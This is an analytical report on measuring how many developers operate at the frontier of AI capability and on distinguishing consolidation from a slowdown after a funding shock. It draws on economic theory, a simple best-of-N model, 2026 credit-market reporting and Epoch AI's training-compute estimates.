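# Tracking how many developers operate at the frontier of AI capability

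## Slower progress or fewer developers: the question and its terms

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given date. A handful of organisations build them. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, if not billions, in computer hardware and power, according to Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption*, so only firms with very rich backers can try. Analysts and regulators count these firms in several ways, and the counts are hardest to interpret when money becomes scarce.

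Suppose lenders become nervous and the AI industry's funding shrinks. Over the next year, one developer sells itself to a larger rival and another stops training its own models. AI progress may have stalled, or the surviving firms may have bought the idle chips, hired the engineers and kept improving their models as quickly as ever. For some months these two situations look much the same from outside, because big models come out only a few times a year and most firms keep the size of their training runs secret. To tell them apart, an observer has to measure the number of developers and the speed of progress separately.

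### Definitions

A developer is an organisation that trains its own large models under one controlling owner. Firms that adapt or resell somebody else's model do not count. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to SpaceX, so the two count as one developer. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, but does not control it, so Anthropic counts separately. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that shareholdings between cloud companies and AI developers keep up the appearance of competition while allowing consolidation. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Sharma's point about incentives is fair, but control is still the better test for a count because ownership stakes vary in size, with no natural place to draw a line.

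Where the frontier ends is also a matter of choice, and press lists of the leading developers differ as a result. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*, from July 2026, lists six: Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. An Associated Press story in September, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), lists four, including xAI under its newer name, SpaceXAI. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), from the start of December, also names four as all the top labs, but includes Microsoft instead of SpaceXAI. None of these differences arose because a developer closed between July and December. None of the lists includes a Chinese firm. Every indicator of the number of developers has this problem in some form, and a count means little unless its author says where the frontier ends.

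One common way to define the frontier is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP measures the total amount of work, not how fast it is done. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the pace of a modern AI chip, would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips would finish in under twelve days (own arithmetic). Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

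A shock is a sudden fall in the money available to AI developers, such as a stock-market crash or a freeze in lending. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, described how one could happen. He compared J.P. Morgan's forecast of $5 trillion of investment by 2030 with AI revenues in the tens of billions, and called the mismatch "a basic math problem". He said he might be wrong if businesses adopt and pay for the technology faster than he expects.

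The remaining two terms are easiest to keep apart with a little notation. Write c_i(t) for the score of developer i's best model at time t, on some agreed scale of capability, and N(t) for the number of developers at the frontier. The best available capability is the highest of these scores:

C(t) = max{c_1(t), c_2(t), …, c_N(t)}

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which C rises. Consolidation is a fall in N, whatever happens to C. Because C is a maximum, any developer except the leader can disappear without immediately lowering it. How C changes afterwards depends on how the remaining developers use the money, chips and staff that are left.

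Progress can slow without C falling. If the best score rose by 12 points a year before a shock and by 6 points a year after it, every new leading model would still set a record, but the rate of progress would have halved. The word "lasting" excludes short delays. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had put off the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. A delay of that length could disappear from the trend within a year.

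### Four possible outcomes

After a shock, N may fall or hold, and the growth of C may fall or hold. That gives four combinations.

| | Number of developers holds | Number of developers falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress keeps its pace** | Neither: loans dry up for a few months, developers cut their marketing budgets, and the next models arrive on time. | Consolidation only: a large developer buys two smaller ones and uses their chips to finish its next model on schedule. |
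| **Progress slows** | Slowdown only: every developer survives, but each goes on training models of last year's size for want of money. | Both: one developer goes bankrupt, and the others can no longer afford larger training runs. |

The difference matters because a slowdown would delay dangerous capabilities relative to the old trend, giving safety researchers and legislators more time. Consolidation alone would give them no extra time and would leave control over the technology in fewer hands. Prospect compares this to American railways in the late nineteenth century, when concentrated economic power led to concentrated political power. Fewer developers would also make a safety agreement easier to reach, at least in principle, since six developers form 15 pairs that must trust each other and three form only 3 (own arithmetic). A government that mistook consolidation for a slowdown would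 relax its safety timetable just when it had more reason to hurry and fewer firms to negotiate with.

### Who expects what

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes the most direct forecast of consolidation in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026). He warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In December 2025 he had already said that three companies controlled two-thirds of the computing power for AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). A few weeks later, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) accused the large technology companies of using their existing market power to become "Big AI".

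American railways did consolidate after a crash, but slowly. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* (Kshirsagar, 2025) recounts how financiers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt lines into larger systems after the Panic of 1873. By the early 1900s, some thirty years and two more panics later (1893 and 1896), seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. The history therefore supports Wheeler on where ownership ended up, but it is weaker evidence about what a single crash does within a year or two, which is the period an observer of AI would care about. It also concerns only N, since railway companies were not competing to build a more capable railway every few months.

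Some investors are also paying for a chance at market dominance. AI developers offered discounts of up to 75% in the summer of 2026, and Persuasion describes the price war as a bet that competition will be temporary and that the survivors will collect monopoly profits. If so, the developers' business plans already assume consolidation, and a shock would only make it happen sooner.

Other critics fear that a deliberate slowdown would leave fewer firms. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to pace its gains in capability, and the heads of rival developers endorsed the idea within hours. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, replied that the American giants fear their competition and would love to stop fighting each other. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the firms' request for an exemption from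 antitrust law a ruse. Karen Webster, who runs the business-news site PYMNTS, argued that rules written in a hurry would favour the front-runners. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov of the software company Savvi AI described the commercial motive. Most business customers do not use the newest models, she said, so developers can earn more by selling what they already have. A slowdown would also invite regulation of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and of the Chinese models that undercut American prices.

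After Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, described how rules could reduce the number of developers. Amodei had suggested mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", Axios reports, because big labs can absorb such fixed costs and small firms cannot. The same audit fee does take a smaller share of a larger budget, but his example was the "long tail of small custom models" inside ordinary companies, and few of the firms that make those are developers at the frontier. Rules could put a thousand of them out of business without changing N. Amodei's answer is that only a law can bind everyone.

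Restraint by the leaders could also raise N. Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer at the lender Credibly, told PYMNTS that pulling back would let whoever keeps going gain ground. If the leaders stop advancing, firms a few months behind them catch up, and a count based on closeness to the leader rises.

Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google filed an antitrust suit in California on 18 September, alleging that the four firms illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions, the Los Angeles Times reported. The allegation is unproven, but if it were true, the slowdown would have happened without consolidation or any shock. Anyone who infers a shortage of money from slower progress therefore has to rule out such an agreement.

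Published forecasts that a bust would slow the frontier itself are harder to find. In the same PYMNTS article, Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, says it makes economic sense to push the frontier only as fast as the market can absorb it, and he expects the pace to moderate on its own. But he is describing ordinary commercial caution, not the effects of a crash. A comparison that Kshirsagar makes for a different purpose supports a better argument. Railway track laid in the 1880s was still in profitable use in the 1920s, whereas AI chips have short working lives, so he doubts that the equipment left over from a bust would become a cheap basis for later growth. It seems to follow that whoever bought bankrupt AI firms would soon need more money for new chips, and that a long shortage of funds would slow the buyer as well. On that reasoning, a funding shock would cause consolidation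 even if it were brief, and would also slow the frontier if it lasted a long time.

### Funding in late 2026

Funding has tightened, but very unevenly. Since October, lenders have sharply raised borrowing costs for companies that build data centres on credit, while the largest cloud companies still borrow on good terms. As of early December, the evidence does not yet show the sudden fall in available funding that would make this a shock.

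The clearest figures come from Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, published on 2 December. Reuters looked at spreads, the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe benchmark, on 110 bonds. Over three months the median spread widened by 118 basis points (1.18 percentage points) for data-centre projects and by 15 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. For CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, it widened by 557 basis points, which pushed the yield on its unsecured bonds to about 17.5%. CoreWeave now plans to avoid such borrowing through 2027. It still expects to pay only 7 to 7.5% on its next loan, because chips secure that loan.

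Borrowing has nonetheless grown. AI-related borrowers have issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, Reuters found, and the big cloud companies' share of that, $279 billion, is over two and a half times what they issued in all of 2025. CNA's *AI borrowers face tough sell in risky corners of US credit market* (2026) reports that even low-rated firms had raised $88 billion by the end of September, against $20 billion in the first eleven months of 2025. Because these totals are cumulative, they would hide a sharp drop in October and November. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* reports that more than 30 financiers were interviewed and all said raising cash had become significantly harder within months. Yet technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars in the same week, and analysts at Citadel Securities, who warned of the strain, were not predicting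 an imminent credit crunch.

Share prices have fallen too. The investment firm Man Group calculated that Oracle, Alphabet and some chipmakers had lost 25 to 45% since June, according to UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely*. Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newly listed shares have dropped below their offer price, but this claim rests on one investment newsletter.

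The effect on the number of developers depends on which of them pay more to borrow. Google, Meta and Microsoft can fund training from their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent company, and SpaceX has other businesses but has borrowed heavily. Bloomberg's *AI Debt Spree Hammers Tech Debt as Traders Rush to Reprice Risk* reported that the price of insurance on SpaceX's debt implied a default risk of about 16% over five years. It attributed the trouble more to a glut of new debt than to any real decline in borrowers' finances. If the gap in borrowing costs persists, it will most hurt developers without a rich parent company, which fits the direction of Wheeler's forecast.

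### Indicators of number and indicators of speed

Most indicators measure how many developers there are. Analysts count the firms whose training compute exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, or a moving one, such as a tenth of the largest training run. Forecasters have projected these counts forward. Governments keep registers of developers and lists of the firms that have signed commitments. Records of mergers, exits and new entrants show individual changes in the count.

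Score gaps between developers belong with the counts because they show how many firms remain within reach of the leader. Two scales measure these gaps. The Arena score is a chess-style rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks. Analysts often convert a gap into a time lag, the number of months a developer takes to reach a score that the leader already has. This lag does not measure the speed of progress, because it can shrink when either the follower speeds up or the leader slows down.

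Other measurements track how fast the frontier moves, mainly the yearly rise in the best ECI score and the growth of the largest training run. Economic theory predicts which way each indicator will move under each of the four outcomes. The car, memory chip and hard disk industries provide a check on the theory, because they lost most of their producers long ago and have records of both the number of firms and the pace of improvement.

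## What economic theory predicts for each outcome

Economists have disagreed since Joseph Schumpeter's work in the 1930s and 1940s about whether industries with fewer firms innovate faster or more slowly. Gilbert (2006) surveyed the models in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* and concluded that no single prediction holds in every market. The effect depends partly on how easily rivals can copy an invention and on whether it lowers the cost of an existing product or creates a new one. Applying these models to AI therefore requires checking each of their assumptions.

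How a shock reduces the number of developers is less disputed, but what then happens to the frontier is harder to predict. *Power Couple?* (2026) models AI developers that compete for the same market while expanding their computing and power supply. If investment in the market falls far enough, the remaining revenue supports only one of them.

### Why fewer firms need not slow progress

John Sutton's theory starts from sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. *Technological concentrations* (Times Higher Education, 2000) explains that he divided them into exogenous costs, which the technology dictates, and endogenous costs, which firms choose, such as advertising or research. When a market doubles in size, its firms spend more on these endogenous costs to win it, so the market may not have room for twice as many firms. Because an intense research race can produce concentration,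 a small number of firms is not evidence that they have stopped competing.

Sutton's distinction also matters after a shock. Suppose frontier developers share $60 billion a year of profit before research costs, and a competitive training programme costs $10 billion, so six can break even. A shock then halves the profit. If the $10 billion is exogenous, only three developers can stay, each training as ambitiously as before. If the cost depends on what rivals spend, all six could survive by cutting their programmes to $5 billion. The shock leads to consolidation in the first case and a slowdown in the second (own example and arithmetic). The second result is fragile because one developer with money from another business could keep spending $10 billion and force the rest to match it or leave.

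According to Gilbert, Sutton's minimum level of concentration assumes free entry, sunk entry costs and firms that at least break even. AI developers clearly have sunk costs. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that high training costs and very low costs of serving each extra customer push the market towards a few producers. But *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, November 2024) found fierce competition. It counted 16 developers whose models had overtaken the original GPT-4, and reported that the leaders' prices barely covered their variable costs. Investors who tolerate losses can keep more developers in business than Sutton's break-even condition allows. A shock removes that tolerance, so the number of developers could fall quickly even if the technology has not changed. The theory also needs customers who will pay for better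 quality, and Maya Mikhailov's remark that most business customers do not use the newest models counts against that.

Schumpeter argued that large firms provide a more stable base for research. One reason is that they gain more from the same improvement. Making models 10% cheaper to run saves $1 billion for a developer with a $10 billion computing bill, but $100 million for one a tenth its size (own arithmetic). Large firms can also spread risk across projects. Kenneth Arrow, who otherwise favoured competition, accepted this point, writing in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) that a large corporation with many small projects acts as its own insurer. Finally, large firms capture more of the benefit of research where copying is easy, which fits AI, since many developers overtook GPT-4 within about twenty months of its release.

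The evidence for Schumpeter's view is weaker for the kind of innovation that advances the AI frontier. Gilbert found modest support for the idea that large businesses profit more from process innovations, which lower the cost of making something. He found little evidence that concentration promotes new products and some evidence that competition does. A more capable AI model is mostly a new product rather than a process innovation, such as a cheaper way to run an existing model.

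The "cleansing" view of recessions holds instead that bad times remove the weakest producers and free resources for better ones. *The Cleansing Effect of Recessions* (Caballero and Hammour, 1994) models an industry in which each new production unit uses the best technology available when it opens and keeps it for life. When demand falls, the industry can open fewer new units or close more old ones. The oldest units become unprofitable first. But if firms open fewer new units, the old ones face less competition and some survive, which Caballero and Hammour call insulation. In US manufacturing data, job destruction responded to recessions much more than job creation did, so the insulation was far from complete.

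In this model, cleansing raises average productivity but does not affect the best technology. With the paper's parameters, closing the least productive 10% of jobs raises average output per worker by 1.1%. The model assumes that the leading technology improves by 2.8% a year regardless of demand, so it cannot be used to test whether a recession slows the frontier. The argument applies to AI more narrowly, in that a weak developer's failure helps the frontier only if a stronger developer gets its chips or staff.

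The "cleansing effect" of recessions, in which the least productive firms fail first, is doubtful after a credit crisis. LSE Business Review's *The 'cleansing effect' of recessions* (2017) describes a model of firms with limited credit in which the effect is weaker after a financial shock. *Reallocation in the Great Recession* found that resources moved between businesses more slowly after 2007, and that this movement raised productivity less than in earlier recessions. Caballero and Hammour concluded in *The Cost of Recessions Revisited* that recessions reduce total restructuring, and in *Creative Destruction and Development* (2000) they linked this reduction to tight financial conditions. When credit is tight, an independent AI developer with the best model might fail while a weaker one with a rich parent company survives.

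### Why fewer firms might slow it

Arrow's case against monopoly rests on what economists now call the replacement effect. Suppose a monopolist earns $40 million a year from an old process and would earn $100 million from a better one. It gains only $60 million a year by inventing the better process, while an outsider with no existing profit gains the full $100 million. If the invention costs the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the outsider will pay for it (own example). Arrow proved that the monopolist's incentive is also weaker for small improvements, where the old process still limits what an outsider can charge.

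Arrow assumed a monopoly that no other firm can enter, an invention that cuts costs, and an inventor who can charge for every use of it. AI developers do not fit these conditions well. A fall from six developers to three would leave no monopolist, and Arrow classed even a temporary monopoly as closer to competition if new firms could still enter with their own innovations. Entry was possible for firms that could afford it. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Rivals can also copy much of what a new model does.

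The replacement effect is weaker in AI for two further reasons. First, it depends on existing profits, and a developer that barely covers its costs has little profit to replace. Second, a monopolist can have more reason than a firm in a duopoly to develop a new product. *Product Innovation Incentives* found that, in a model where the new product competes with the old one, this happens if, and only if, the new product is the better of the two. New frontier models usually meet this condition.

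Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) tried to reconcile the two traditions in *Competition and Innovation*. They compared profit margins in British industries with firms' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, using data on 311 firms in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. Patenting first rose with competition and then fell, forming an inverted U. Because innovation can itself change competition, they also used privatisations, merger investigations and the European single market as outside causes of changes in competition, and still found an inverted U.

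Their explanation uses industries with two firms each. When the firms are level, tougher competition squeezes the profits of standing still, so each tries harder to get ahead. When one is behind, tougher competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it tries less. In symbols, the research rates of a level firm and a laggard are:

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

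Here π₁ is the leader's profit, and h is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, even if it spends nothing. Δ measures competition, from 0.5 when level firms collude fully to 1 when they do not collude. With h = 0.2 and π₁ = 0.5, moving from full collusion to none raises a level firm's research rate from 0.53 to 0.82 and lowers a laggard's from 0.42 to 0.29. These changes largely cancel out, so the total rate of innovation starts at 0.782, peaks at 0.785 and ends at 0.753 (own arithmetic). With other values, the total can rise and fall more sharply or have no peak.

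The main difficulty in applying this work to AI is that Aghion and colleagues measured profit margins, not the number of firms. Their model always has two firms, so it cannot show directly what happens when six firms become three. It also assumes that a leader never innovates while it is ahead, because its rival would immediately copy the leader's previous technology. AI leaders behave differently; for example, Korinek and Vipra counted seven OpenAI model updates in under twenty months, several of them soon after a rival had taken first place.

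AI developers' margins were near zero in 2024, and the discounts of summer 2026 suggest they still are. If so, developers sit at the highly competitive end of the inverted U, where slightly less competition might speed up innovation. But Aghion and colleagues also found that innovation peaks at a higher level of competition in industries whose firms are closely matched, and the leading AI models are closely matched. The inverted U therefore doesn't clearly predict whether a small consolidation would speed up or slow down innovation. A merger that left one developer with high margins and no close rival would be a clearer reason to expect slower progress.

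### The frontier as the best of N results

A small model helps to put rough sizes on these effects. Suppose each developer's score depends on the training compute it uses and on luck:

c_i = a · ln K_i + σ · z_i

K_i is developer i's training compute, and the logarithm means that every doubling of it adds the same number of points. The constant a sets how many. Luck, z_i, stands for good or bad research bets. It follows the standard normal distribution, independently for each developer, and σ sets its size. If all N developers use the same compute K, the expected best score is:

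C = a · ln K + σ · m(N)

where m(N) is the expected highest of N draws. This is 1.27 for six developers, 1.03 for four and 0.85 for three.

If each developer's compute grows fivefold a year, a round figure for illustration, it doubles about every five months (12 × ln 2 / ln 5 = 5.2). If two equal developers merge and use all their chips for one training run, the largest run doubles once, which puts the merged developer about five months ahead of where either would have been alone. After that, its compute grows fivefold a year, as before. The arithmetic here and in the rest of this model is this report's own.

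The loss of variety works against this gain. Going from six developers to three lowers the expected best draw by 0.42 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of luck is worth three months of progress, this is a one-time delay of about 1.3 months. If the six merge in pairs, the doubled compute more than offsets this delay and leaves the frontier nearly four months ahead. The merger would set the frontier back only if a standard deviation of luck were worth more than about twelve months. If three developers close and nobody uses their chips, the frontier falls 1.3 months behind and then advances at its old pace.

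Arrow argued that early in a line of research nobody knows which approach will work, so it is better to begin with many and drop the less promising ones. This is a reason to take the variety term seriously, but its assumption that developers' results are independent is weak. AI developers hire from each other and read the same papers, so they often choose the same approaches. If they shared three quarters of the variance in luck, halving their number would reduce the variety term by only 0.21 standard deviations. A merged developer could also run two research programmes side by side, though it could not then use the same chips for a single training run of twice the size.

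A shortage of money slows the growth of K itself, so unlike a merger, it changes the slope of the frontier's trend. If compute only doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, the frontier would improve at 43% of its old rate. It would be about seven months behind the old trend after one year and more than twenty months behind after three, and the gap would keep growing for as long as the shortage lasted.

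A merger and a slowdown in compute growth can hide each other's effects for a while. If two equal developers merge just as compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year, the merger's five-month gain offsets the shortfall for about nine months. Someone who looked at the best score during that period could easily conclude that the slowdown had done no harm.

### When consolidation also changes the slope

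The model separates level from slope by assuming that each survivor keeps raising its compute at the old rate. That assumption fails if weaker rivalry also reduces investment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition, and the belief that whoever arrives first will gain enormously, raise AI research spending. Losing half the rivals might remove some of that pressure. *Standing on the Shoulders of Midgets* describes a similar effect between a dominant firm and a small rival. As the dominant firm grows stronger, its rival has less reason to innovate. The dominant firm tries hardest when it is behind, which now rarely happens, so innovation falls in the long run. The hard-disk industry offers a useful check, because Igami and Uetake studied how its firms' incentives changed as mergers reduced their number.

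Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race between AI developers. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research, knowing that speed improves its chance of a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all of them share. With more developers, each spends a larger share of its compute on this research, provided the total danger does not grow with their number. If every extra developer brings its own danger, those shares can fall instead. The prize and the danger are scenario assumptions, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

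Gan's timing formula shows that even a large cut in research can lower the amount of compute used for research without slowing its growth. The scenario starts with an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field. This takes 18 months if half of all compute goes to capability research. Halving that share lengthens it to only 22.1 months, because total compute keeps doubling every six months and each later stage has more of it. Gan assumes this growth instead of deriving it from competition, so in the model weaker rivalry can reduce the share of compute used for research but not the growth of total compute.

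If the growth rate of compute is halved in the same formula and the research share is unchanged, the journey takes 22.5 months, almost the same delay as halving the research share. If the journey had originally taken five years, halving the research share would lengthen it to about 66 months, and halving the growth rate would lengthen it to about 97 (own arithmetic). So over a year or so, a lower level and slower growth can be almost impossible to tell apart.

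The rule also fails when developers share discoveries. The best-of-N model draws luck afresh for each generation of models and carries none of it forward. If every developer instead learns from the best model of the last generation and starts the next one from there, going from six developers to three loses another 0.42 standard deviations in every generation. With two generations a year, and one standard deviation of luck again worth three months, this would slow progress by about 13% (own arithmetic). Arrow pointed out that a discovery is also an input into later discoveries, which is a reason to take this case seriously. The size of the effect depends on how much developers can learn from each other's models and papers.

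A merger could also raise the slope if the larger developer can borrow cheaply enough to expand faster than either original developer could. Or it could put the merged developer so far ahead that the others give up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lists the discouragement of laggards as a standard subject of research on technology races. The level-and-slope rule is a reasonable starting point, and it is most reliable for mild consolidation among developers who still have close rivals and whose access to money has not changed.

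### The predicted signs

The table compares each indicator with the path it would have taken without the shock. A plus means a higher number, a wider gap or more exits. A minus means the opposite, and 0 means no lasting change. The third row assumes that the leaders slow down while the developers behind them keep going.

| Outcome | Growth of the largest run | Slope of the best score | Number of developers near the leader | Gap from first to fifth | Exits |
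|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Consolidation only** | 0, perhaps after one jump | 0, perhaps after one step | − | + | + |
| **Slowdown only** | − | − | + | − | 0 |
| **Both** | − | − | + or − | + or − | + |

The third row has a plus because a shortage of money can slow the leader more than the developers behind it, which brings more of them near the frontier. Suppose the leader's score rises by 12 points a year and the fifth developer is 6 points behind, a time lag of six months. The leader can no longer afford larger runs, and its pace drops to 6 points a year. The fifth developer keeps gaining 12 points a year because it can still pay for the smaller run it was planning and can copy methods that the leader has already shown to work. The gap is 3 points after six months and closes after a year (own arithmetic). The number of developers within 3 points of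 the leader would therefore rise while the frontier slowed.

The effect cannot last, because a follower that catches up has nobody left to copy. It also disappears if everyone slows down together. If progress slows from 12 points a year to 6, a 6-point gap stays the same in points, but the follower needs twelve months to cover it instead of six.

Under consolidation, the gap between first and fifth place usually widens because a lower-scoring developer moves into fifth. For example, if seven developers score 100, 98, 96, 94, 92, 86 and 84, fifth place is 8 points behind the leader. If the developers on 98 and 94 leave, the one on 84 becomes fifth and the gap grows to 16, although no remaining model has changed. But Aghion and colleagues found wider technology gaps in more competitive industries, so weaker competition might eventually narrow the gap again. The plus in the table is therefore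 a prediction for the first months after an exit.

When progress at the frontier slows and some developers exit, the count can rise, fall or stay the same. For example, two of five developers near the frontier might close in the same year that two others catch up with a stalled leader. The count would still be five, and someone tracking only the count would miss both the slowdown and the exits.

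## Counting developers by estimated training compute

Checking these predictions requires a list of developers, and estimates of training compute provide one. Epoch AI keeps a public table of every model it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, a fixed threshold that the European Union's AI Act also uses. The table lists 33 models from 12 developers, and the newest model dates from mid-2025. Stricter cut-offs reduce the number of developers to five or two, depending on the cut-off. How informative these counts are depends on how Epoch AI estimates training compute.

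### How Epoch AI finds the models

Epoch AI looks for candidates among new releases from leading AI companies, at the top of benchmark leaderboards, and among the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. It checked all recent releases from seven companies with enough chips for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It looked more briefly at other organisations in its database.

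Epoch AI used leaderboards to find lesser-known developers. It took the lowest score among three early models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra) and looked for any model that matched or beat it. For Chinese developers, it searched two more leaderboards and checked every model that beat models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP. Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared their output with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and considered whether the developer had enough chips for a larger run.

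A search like this cannot find a model that its developer never announced. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) acknowledged this limit in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which describes an earlier search with a threshold a hundred times lower. For that search, Epoch AI checked websites in 15 languages, confirmed 81 models and listed another 86 that might qualify. Unannounced models should be less of a problem at 10^25 FLOP, because a company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a model usually wants to sell it.

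### How it estimates their compute

If a developer publishes the size of its model and of its training data, Epoch AI counts the operations. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the usual rule for language models:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion tokens (own arithmetic).

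If only the chips and the training time are public, Epoch AI uses those instead:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. OpenAI said that one version of ImageGPT, an early image model, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the estimate would have been 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP (own arithmetic).

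When a developer publishes too little for either formula, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve. It uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's score, then takes the median of these estimates across all available benchmarks. Newer models score higher for the same compute, so Epoch AI excludes older models that were less efficient than the Llama-3 family when fitting the curves.

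This method is unreliable for models that answer nearly every question correctly, because an S-shaped curve is almost flat near the top. On a standard logistic curve, a one-point error at a score of 95% shifts the estimated logarithm of compute by about five times as much as the same error at 50% (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI tested the benchmark method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from the others. Across seven comparisons, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the comparisons involved models below the threshold, and the method wrongly placed two of these above it. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but its scores implied 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama-3 model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but its scores implied 2.0 × 10^25. The method correctly placed the other two comparisons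 above the threshold. Seven comparisons are too few to prove a bias, but errors like these would make the list too long.

Compute estimates made from benchmark scores are also not independent of those scores. If Epoch AI inferred a developer's compute from its test results, the developer's high place on a leaderboard does not confirm the estimate. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how compute affects benchmark performance.

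### Twelve developers, five or two

OpenAI has eight of the 33 models, Google six and Anthropic five. Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Zhipu have two each, and Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and NVIDIA have one each. Microsoft has none, although Epoch AI reviewed its releases closely and Axios named it among the four top labs in December 2026.

The largest run in the table is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Five developers had a model within a factor of ten of that: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Only xAI and Anthropic had a model above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's inclusion in that pair depends on Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

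Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative ones have no numerical value. The high-precision estimates cover seven developers, so a count that used only these estimates would include Inflection and NVIDIA but leave out three of the leaders, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The table below shows which of the 12 developers would stay on the list if each one's largest estimate were too high by the benchmark method's average error, or by the upper end of that error's interval. Figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so a developer stays on the list if its figure is at least 1 (own arithmetic).

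| Developer | Largest estimated model | Estimate | Divided by 2.2 | Divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3 | 46 | 20.9 | 9.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 | 2.4 | 1.04 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
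| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Aramco | Metabrain AI | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Inflection | Inflection-2 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

If the compute estimates were too high by a factor of 2.2, Mistral, NVIDIA, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection would drop out of the count, leaving seven developers. If they were too high by a factor of 5, Zhipu and ByteDance would also drop out, and Google would be exactly at the threshold.

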